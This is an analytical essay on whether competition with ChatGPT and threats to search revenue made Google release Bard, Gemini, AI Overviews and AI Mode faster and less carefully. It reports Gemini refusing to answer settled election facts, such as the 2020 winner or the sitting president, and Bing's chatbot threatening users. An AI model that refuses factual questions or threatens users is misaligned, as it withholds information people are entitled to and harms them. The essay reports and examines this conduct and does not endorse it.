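In December 2023 Google announced that it would limit the election questions that Bard and its AI summaries in search would answer. No law required the limits, which Google said it was adopting "out of an abundance of caution". By March 2024 it was applying them in the United States, India and other countries with elections that year. When Reuters asked the chatbot, by then renamed Gemini, about the contest between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, it replied that it was still learning how to answer and suggested a Google search.

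Google was under political pressure in India at the time. In February a minister had said that Gemini broke Indian law in its answer to whether Narendra Modi, the prime minister, was a fascist. The government then told companies to seek permission before releasing unreliable AI models, but dropped this demand within weeks. The dispute gave Google another reason to apply its election policy strictly, though it could not have prompted the policy, which Google had announced two months earlier.

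OpenAI chose a narrower limit. ChatGPT directed Americans who asked how or where to vote to an official information site, but it still discussed candidates and past results. In June 2024, WIRED found that Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot both refused to say who had won the 2020 presidential election, while ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answered correctly. Google and Microsoft also ran search engines, which fits the idea that established companies have more to lose from a wrong answer than newer companies do.

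That August, Google extended the restrictions to AI Overviews and to Gemini's image generator, among other products. In March 2025, four months after the American election, TechCrunch found that Gemini still declined political questions that its main rivals would answer. It sometimes would not name the sitting president, or got the answer wrong. Google does not appear to have announced an end date for the restrictions, or published tests showing that Gemini had become accurate enough to relax them. Outsiders can't tell whether Google made any later loosening because Gemini's answers had improved or because it was embarrassed to refuse questions that ChatGPT handled easily.

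The election limit is the strongest of the three cases for the view that Google stayed cautious, because the company set it itself and accepted that Gemini would look worse than its competitors for a year. But Google gave up less than it seems, because Gemini sent people to Google Search, where Google could still show them ads. The limit also protected Google from politicians, who could punish it far more easily for a biased answer than for a refusal.

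Such a rule also treats settled facts and contested opinions alike. Google's search summaries made the opposite mistake of giving wrong answers. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* cites overviews that still named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor after he had left office. The group, which campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, has used new EU rules to request Google's data on the risks to the media.

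### Teenagers and younger children

Bard was open only to adults when it launched in March 2023. OpenAI's terms already allowed teenagers from 13 to use ChatGPT with a parent's permission, although the company did little to check users' ages. Google set its stricter rule voluntarily, giving up an audience that was quickly adopting ChatGPT for schoolwork.

Google opened its AI summaries in search to American teenagers in September 2023 and Bard to teenagers in most countries that November. It trained Bard to recognise subjects unsuitable for young people, such as illegal drugs, and added rules to keep such material out of its answers. The first time a teenager asked a factual question, Bard automatically checked its answer against Google Search. Google also consulted child-safety organisations and showed new users a short video about AI's limits.

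Google appears to have made this change more because of what it had learned than because of competitive pressure. It had watched adults use Bard for eight months, and it replaced a complete ban with protections aimed at specific dangers. If it had only wanted to catch up with OpenAI, it could have lowered the minimum age and done nothing else. However, automatic checking helps only if users read the result, and Google published no measure of how well the protections worked.

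Google again set a stricter limit in Europe. In early March 2025 it announced that teenagers could use AI Overviews, but three weeks later it restricted the European launch to adults. If Google believed the summaries were safe for American teenagers, it probably excluded European ones for legal reasons or to stage the launch.

Google's decision about younger children looks less cautious. In May 2025 The New York Times reported that Google was about to offer Gemini to children under 13 whose parents managed their accounts through Family Link, its parental-control service. Google told parents that it would not use the children's data to train its models and that they could switch the chatbot off. It also warned that Gemini could make mistakes and might show children things their parents would not want them to see, and it advised parents to explain to their children that the chatbot was not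 human.

OpenAI still excluded children under 13, so Google now had the looser rule. Two advocacy groups, Fairplay and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate, objecting that Google gave children access unless a parent turned it off. US law requires a parent's verifiable consent before a company collects personal data from a child under 13, and the groups argued that emailing parents in advance did not meet that requirement.

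Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, rated both the under-13 and the teenage versions of Gemini "high risk" that September. It concluded that both were essentially the adult product with extra safety features, and found that they could still give children unsafe mental health advice and inappropriate material about sex and drugs. Google replied that it had specific protections for users under 18, which it tested with outside experts. It admitted that some answers had not worked as intended and said it had added safeguards.

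By then Google had almost two years' experience with teenagers, so it should have had good evidence about where its protections failed. Yet Common Sense Media found faults that Google had set out to prevent in 2023, which counts against the idea that Google extended access because it had solved the problem. Competition for young users is a plausible alternative explanation, though no public evidence shows that it determined the timing.

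### Why a mistake could cost Google more

Google had more trust to lose than a start-up, as Jeff Dean told staff in 2022, because it puts AI into products that, in Doshi's words, "billions of people use every day". The law widened this difference, because the largest fine under the GDPR depends on the size of the whole company:

maximum fine = €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is larger

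Alphabet's revenue in 2022 was about $283 billion, so its maximum fine was about $11 billion. A start-up with revenue of $100 million would face a maximum of €20 million, which could hurt it just as badly in proportion to its size. But a start-up that sells only a chatbot has to take that risk to have any business at all. Google had less to lose by waiting a month to satisfy a regulator than by risking a fine, because Bard earned it little or nothing in 2023 and the fine would have been calculated on search revenue too.

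Some rules applied to Google but not to its newer rivals. The Digital Markets Act covers only companies the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and the first list, in September 2023, included Alphabet but not OpenAI. RTÉ's *Google should allow third-party search engines access to data, EU says* describes an April 2026 proposal under the act to make Google share search data with competitors, including AI chatbots that can search the web. Google said it would fight the measures, which it believed would endanger users' privacy.

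Google's share of the search market also made it the obvious target for complaints. Publishers filed complaints against AI Overviews with the European Commission and in Germany, arguing that they could not keep their articles out of the summaries without also losing their place in ordinary search results. Because Google controls most searches, that argument has far more force against it than against Microsoft's Bing, which had also added AI answers but held only around 4% of the market, according to Negreiro.

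In the United States, the monopoly ruling gave Google another reason to be careful. Judge Mehta ordered the company to end its exclusive search contracts and share some data with competitors, but did not make it sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for distribution (Lima-Strong, 2025, *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*). The penalty was lighter partly because Google had not turned its dominance in search into a clear lead in AI. Mehta warned that he could reconsider banning the payments if competition did not recover, and a technical committee would monitor the company for six years.

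This kind of exposure can delay a release without making Google less willing to accept false answers. Lawyers may block an accurate summary because of publishers' rights, or approve a chatbot that invents facts because it raises no privacy concerns. The exposure also didn't always slow Google down. Mehta issued his remedies on 2 September 2025, while the EU's case was still open, and Google brought AI Mode to much of Europe five weeks later.

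## Was the threat to search the cause?

Google's release pace did not consistently rise and fall with the threat to search, and companies with no search engine to protect did not consistently behave differently from Google. This weakens the case that fear of losing searches to chatbots made Google hurry.

### How long each release took

| Release | Time to launch | Review beforehand | Limits at launch | Faults found afterwards |
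|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, March 2023 | 111 days after ChatGPT | Staff tests, and a risk evaluation that the head of the review team edited | Adults on a waitlist in the US and UK | False and hateful text when researchers asked for it |
| Gemini's pictures of people, February 2024 | 16 weeks after an opt-in image test in search | Several internal reviews; some testers wanted people left out | No opt-in | False historical pictures; withdrawn after 21 days |
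| AI Overviews, May 2024 | 531 days after ChatGPT, with about a year of opt-in tests | Attempts to make it fail, sample searches, some live traffic | US only, at first for signed-in users | Advice to eat rocks and glue; misleading health answers |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Open to the public 84 days before general availability | Internal safety tests; most outside tests came later | An "experimental" label | Passed an early-warning level for help with cyberattacks |
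| AI Mode, May 2025 | 76 days after its test began | Internal evaluations and trusted testers | US only, in a separate tab | No published error rate |

The intervals start from different events, so they can't show on their own whether Google sped up. A fairer count begins when Google first let outsiders try a product and ends when it dropped the waitlist or opt-in. By that count, Bard took 93 days, AI Overviews about a year and AI Mode 76 days. Google's pace in early 2023 was already close to its pace with AI Mode. The exception was AI Overviews, the only one of the three that people would see without choosing it.

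The 111 days between ChatGPT's launch and Bard's release also exclude the years Google had already spent on LaMDA, while AI Mode inherited the ranking and safety systems of AI Overviews. ChatGPT's launch is a poor point from which to measure AI Mode's release, which came 902 days later. OpenAI did not add web search to ChatGPT until 31 October 2024, 201 days before Google announced AI Mode's general release.

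### How large the threat was

In April 2023 The New York Times reported that Samsung was considering replacing Google with Bing as the default search engine on its phones. According to internal messages the newspaper had seen, Google's reaction was "panic". The Samsung contract brought in an estimated $3 billion a year, less than 2% of Google's search revenue in 2022. But Google had a much larger contract with Apple, which might have followed Samsung. In May The Wall Street Journal reported that Samsung would not switch soon. Two years later, Bing still held around 4% of the search market.

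A more direct sign of lost searches came in May 2025, when Eddy Cue, Apple's head of services, testified that searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years. He blamed AI, Fortune (2025) reported. Alphabet's shares fell 7.51%, a loss of roughly $140 billion in market value, according to MLex. Google replied that searches were still growing overall, including those from Apple's devices. heise online's *Fewer searches with Google in Safari* noted that the company gave no details.

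Both statements can be true, because the Safari figure leaves out searches that iPhone users make in Google's own app or in Chrome. Cue was also not a neutral witness, because Apple received about $20 billion a year from Google and so had a motive to defend that arrangement by presenting the market as already competitive, as Evans (2025) noted.

The most detailed public evidence is in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), in which Judge Mehta set out his remedies for Google's monopoly. He found that chatbots were "not yet close to replacing" search engines. By Google's estimate, ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day in March 2025, while Google's own Gemini app received 140 million. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year:

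5 trillion ÷ 365 ≈ 13.7 billion a day

ChatGPT therefore received at most about 9% as many queries as Google Search, and many of them were requests that nobody would send to a search engine, such as writing code.

Chatbots had also taken few of the searches that matter most to advertisers. Sissie Hsiao, who had led the Bard project, testified that Google tracks the "cannibalization" of search by chatbots and that the Gemini app was not diverting many searches. People rarely used chatbots to shop or to reach a particular website, and searches for a particular website make up nearly 12% of Google searches. But Pichai expected chatbots to answer more commercial questions in future, and told the court that these were not fundamentally different from other questions.

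American searches on Google had grown by 1.5% to 2% since AI Overviews launched. Reid had announced an increase of over 10%, but only for the types of search that show an overview. The two figures would roughly agree if those types made up 15% to 20% of all searches. Something other than AI Overviews may have caused part of the growth.

Google's witnesses had a reason to exaggerate the threat in 2025, since a court has less reason to impose strict remedies on a monopolist that faces strong new competitors. Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) attributed Google's avoiding the most severe remedies to Mehta's view that AI already threatened its business. Hsiao's testimony that few searches were moving to Gemini is more believable because it did not help Google's case.

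Google's search revenue rose 38% in the three years after ChatGPT appeared, from $162.5 billion in 2022 to $175.0 billion in 2023, $198.1 billion in 2024 and $224.5 billion in 2025. The collapse that some people feared in December 2022 did not happen. These figures don't prove that Google kept all its users, though, because revenue can grow while searches fall if advertisers pay more for each click.

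AI first visibly hurt search revenue through Google's own product. Search revenue growth slowed for a second straight quarter in the third quarter of 2026, and Google gave lower ad revenue from AI Mode as one reason, according to *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026). Amr Awadallah had described this danger in 2022, and it appeared in Google's accounts before any large loss of searches to a rival did.

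### Whether Google's pace followed the threat

| Period | Signs of a threat to search | Growth in search revenue | Google's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to March 2023 | ChatGPT's rise and Microsoft's new Bing | 4% shortly before | Bard in 111 days |
| April 2023 to May 2024 | Samsung considered Bing, then stayed | 8% in 2023 | A year of tests for AI Overviews |
| March to May 2025 | Searches in Safari fell | 13% in 2025 | AI Mode in 76 days |
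| November 2025 to March 2026 | Google reported people using search more | 17%, then 19% | New Gemini models in search on their release day |

The first two periods fit the search explanation well. Google hurried when it knew least about what ChatGPT and Bing would do, and took longer over its results page after Bing failed to win many users. But Google had good reason to be slower there anyway, because mistakes on that page would reach far more people.

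The threat to search explains the third period less well than it first appears. Google announced AI Mode's general release 13 days after Cue testified, but it had begun testing AI Mode in March, before the fall in Safari searches he described, and had opened it to everyone in Labs on 1 May. Google could see its own traffic long before Cue mentioned it in court, but Pichai had told staff to move faster in December 2024, at the end of a year in which search revenue grew by 13%. In Alphabet's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), he told investors that the company was "shipping new products faster than ever".

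The last period counts against the simple explanation that Google released AI faster because search was under threat. According to Pichai, search revenue grew by 17% in the final quarter of 2025 (*Q4 earnings call*) and by 19% in the next quarter (*Q1 2026 earnings call*; Pichai, 2026). Google's core business had rarely looked safer, yet the company was now adding new models to search on the day it released them.

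Google's leaders may have been responding to what they expected rather than to what had already happened. OpenAI wanted to turn ChatGPT into a "super assistant" that could perform any task, and one of its executives testified that search was a necessary part of that plan. Even a small chance of a large loss can justify a strong response. In 2022, a one-in-ten chance of losing a tenth of search revenue would have been worth:

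$162.5 billion × 10% × 10% ≈ $1.6 billion a year

Strong revenue might even be a result of Google's response, if AI Overviews kept people from leaving. But this version of the explanation fits both rising and falling revenue, so Google's accounts can't show whether it is right. Google's actions outside search and the actions of other companies are better tests.

### Other reasons to move faster

The strongest rival explanation is a race among AI developers to build the most capable general model. If that race were the cause, Google would have hurried even with models that had no immediate role in search, and would have kept hurrying when search was doing well. Gemini 2.5 Pro fits the first prediction, because Google gave it to hundreds of millions of free users before publishing its safety results and eight weeks before putting it into search. The same-day releases of Gemini 3 fit the second.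 The New York Times reported that in February 2025 Sergey Brin urged employees working on Gemini to work about 60 hours a week and told them they were in the final race to artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can match people at most intellectual work.

Witnesses in the District Court described the same race. Hsiao had never seen fiercer competition in more than 20 years in technology. A Google colleague said the top companies were "always leapfrogging each other", and Hsiao said that no model ever led by much. If a new model will be the best for only a few weeks, a month of extra testing uses up most of the time the model has to attract attention. Google's legal position gave its employees a reason to stress competition, but Nick Turley of OpenAI agreed that the field was very competitive.

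The threat to search explains Bard's timing and Google's decision to put AI answers on its most valuable page better than the wider AI race does. If Google had wanted only the best model, it could have kept its chatbot separate from search and avoided both the embarrassment over AI Overviews and the later loss of ad revenue. The wider race better explains Gemini 2.5 Pro and the continued speed after late 2025. ChatGPT started both pressures at once, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects in the first few months.

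Cloud computing gave Google another reason to release models quickly. Businesses rent Google's computers and models, and they can take their work to Microsoft or Amazon. This explanation predicts speed in tools for developers, which is where Google released its May 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro early. It also predicts that the pressure would grow as the cloud business did. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives figures that allow a comparison with search. In the third quarter of 2026, cloud revenue rose 103% to $30.71 billion and search revenue rose 12% to $63.35 billion:

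extra cloud revenue = 30.71 − 30.71 ÷ 2.03 ≈ $15.6 billion

extra search revenue = 63.35 − 63.35 ÷ 1.12 ≈ $6.8 billion

By then the cloud business was adding more than twice as much revenue as search. In 2023 the cloud business was far smaller, with revenue of $33.1 billion, and its customers had no need for Bard or AI-written search results.

Better models could also have shortened the wait before release without any change in Google's standards. In that case, the faults found after each launch should have become rarer or less serious. The accuracy of AI Overviews did improve in late 2025 and early 2026, though their links became less useful for checking the answers. But Bard ran on a small version of a model that Google already had and considered unreliable. Better models don't explain its launch, or Google's decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing its test results.

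Pressure from investors is harder to separate from the threat to search, because search was their main worry. If investors alone had set the pace, Google should have slowed down whenever its shares fell after an error. Yet it opened Bard to the public six weeks after Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value, and Bard still tended to invent facts. Google also suspended Gemini's pictures of people before Alphabet lost about $90 billion in market value, so the fall in the shares did not prompt that decision.

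In October 2026 investors had the opposite concern, that a popular AI product earned too little. The fall in Alphabet's shares erased nearly $500 billion in market value, according to *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Google was already expanding advertising in AI Mode, including during longer conversations, when it reported its results the day before. Those results also showed a 24% fall in net income, mostly because of investment losses, so AI Mode may not have caused the whole fall in the share price.

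In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and Pichai said this would speed up its progress. The merger may help explain why model development sped up across the company from roughly late 2023. But it came a month after Bard opened to the public, so it cannot have caused that launch, and it was probably itself a response to OpenAI. Competition for researchers had not been enough by itself to make Google less cautious about releases. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left in 2021 after Google would not release their chatbot, and the company still kept LaMDA private for more than a year. Losing talented people may have added to the pressure later.

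Looser American policy can explain only what changed after January 2025, when President Trump revoked an order that had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without its documents two months later fits this explanation. But Google had already rushed Bard out under President Biden, and it published Gemini 3's model card on time in November 2025, even though the order had not been restored. Not all the rules became looser, either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices, reports that Google DeepMind and several rivals published fuller safety policies as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU.

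### Companies with less search revenue to protect

Anthropic is a useful comparison because it had no search engine. It finished training the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 but kept it private, saying it wanted to do more safety testing and did not want to start a race. It released Claude to business customers on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT and a week before Bard.

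Anthropic had no search advertising at stake, yet it also held back a chatbot and then released it soon after a rival released one. This makes Google's account of its delay somewhat more plausible and weakens the case that only a threat to search could have ended it. However, Anthropic was a start-up that needed customers to survive, whereas Google could have kept earning money from search for some time.

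Microsoft opened its AI version of Bing, which used OpenAI's technology, to people on a waitlist 69 days after ChatGPT's launch. Microsoft had a tiny share of the search market, so it had far more to gain than to lose. Within ten days it limited the length of conversations, because in long ones the chatbot had threatened some users and told one that it loved him. Google had kept a similar chatbot private for fear of that kind of embarrassment, and Microsoft's experience suggests the fear was reasonable.

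Meta took much longer, announcing its AI assistant in September 2023, 301 days after ChatGPT's release, although it had tested an earlier chatbot with the public in 2022. Like Google, Meta earns its money from advertising, but its ads run on social networks, which ChatGPT did not threaten in the same way. Its slower response is some evidence that the threat to search mattered, but Meta is only one company, and it was putting much of its effort into models that other developers could download and use.

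### What the safety gradings can show

Independent groups have graded these companies' safety practices since the launches. AI Lab Watch (2025) scored them as percentages, giving the most weight to how companies assess their models' risks. The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade companies from A to F. It graded eight companies in winter 2025 (Fortune, 2025) and nine in July 2026.

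| Company | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute, winter 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27% | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 17% | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 21% | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 5% | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Microsoft | 3% | Not graded | Not graded |

Google ranks near the top of a group of companies that generally score poorly on safety. Reviewers disagree about whether it ranks above OpenAI. AI Lab Watch put Google DeepMind ahead in July 2025, while *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) reported that the Future of Life Institute put OpenAI ahead. Microsoft's very low score may partly reflect its reliance on OpenAI's models.

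The grades do not follow the order in which the companies released their chatbots. Anthropic released its chatbot a week before Google and has the best grades, while Meta released its chatbot almost 200 days after Google and has much worse ones. With so few companies, this can't rule out a link between speed and caution, but a fast launch is a poor guide to the rest of a company's safety work.

Some of the detailed scores match Google's record more closely. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 13% for sharing information about risks, against 32% for OpenAI and 35% for Anthropic, less than four months after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without its safety results. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside the company could stop a release without the agreement of senior executives. Employees and managers had a similar disagreement over Bard, when the reviewers who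 wanted to block the launch turned out to lack the power to do so.

Both groups concentrate on severe dangers, internal rules and openness. They didn't set out to measure the faults that most embarrassed Google, such as advice to eat rocks, so a company could get a good grade despite them. Some of the indicators reflect the graders' own views. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and it considers whether a company has endorsed a 2025 public statement on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The grades in this comparison begin in 2025, too late to show whether Google became less careful after ChatGPT.

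### Whether competition shortens safety tests

Companies with and without search engines made the clearest change recorded in the 2026 index. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do, although the index's summary does not list which companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it. Fear of losing search revenue can't have motivated Anthropic or OpenAI, so the wider race is the more likely reason.

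Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman described how such a race might work in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a mathematical model of teams competing to build a powerful AI first. Safety work slows a team down, so each team's position in the race is:

position = capability − safety effort

Suppose one team has a capability of 10, and its only rival has 7 and gives up none of it for safety. The leader can give up almost 3 for safety and still win. If the rival improves to 9, the leader can give up less than 1. In the full model, adding more teams can make a disaster more likely, and so can letting the teams know more about one another's progress. Google's position changed in a similar way when ChatGPT appeared, because Google had thought it was comfortably ahead and then learned that it had a close competitor. But the model assumes that the first team to finish takes the prize,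 and Google has recovered well from finishing second with its chatbot.

In *Race to the Bottom*, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied real races in biology, among scientists who work out the shapes of proteins. The quality of each result in this field can be measured objectively. The most promising projects attracted more competitors, and scientists finished them faster but did them less well. The pattern was weaker among researchers in publicly funded consortia, who had less to gain from publishing first. This difference makes it more likely that competition lowered the quality, and not just that the promising proteins were harder to study.

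For AI, the most direct report concerns OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test new models for dangers, down from months. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. One person who tested GPT-4 under the longer schedule told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months in.

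No comparable figures from Google are public. The closest evidence is that employees who tested its image generator asked for more time to fix the problems they had found, but that product had little to do with search.
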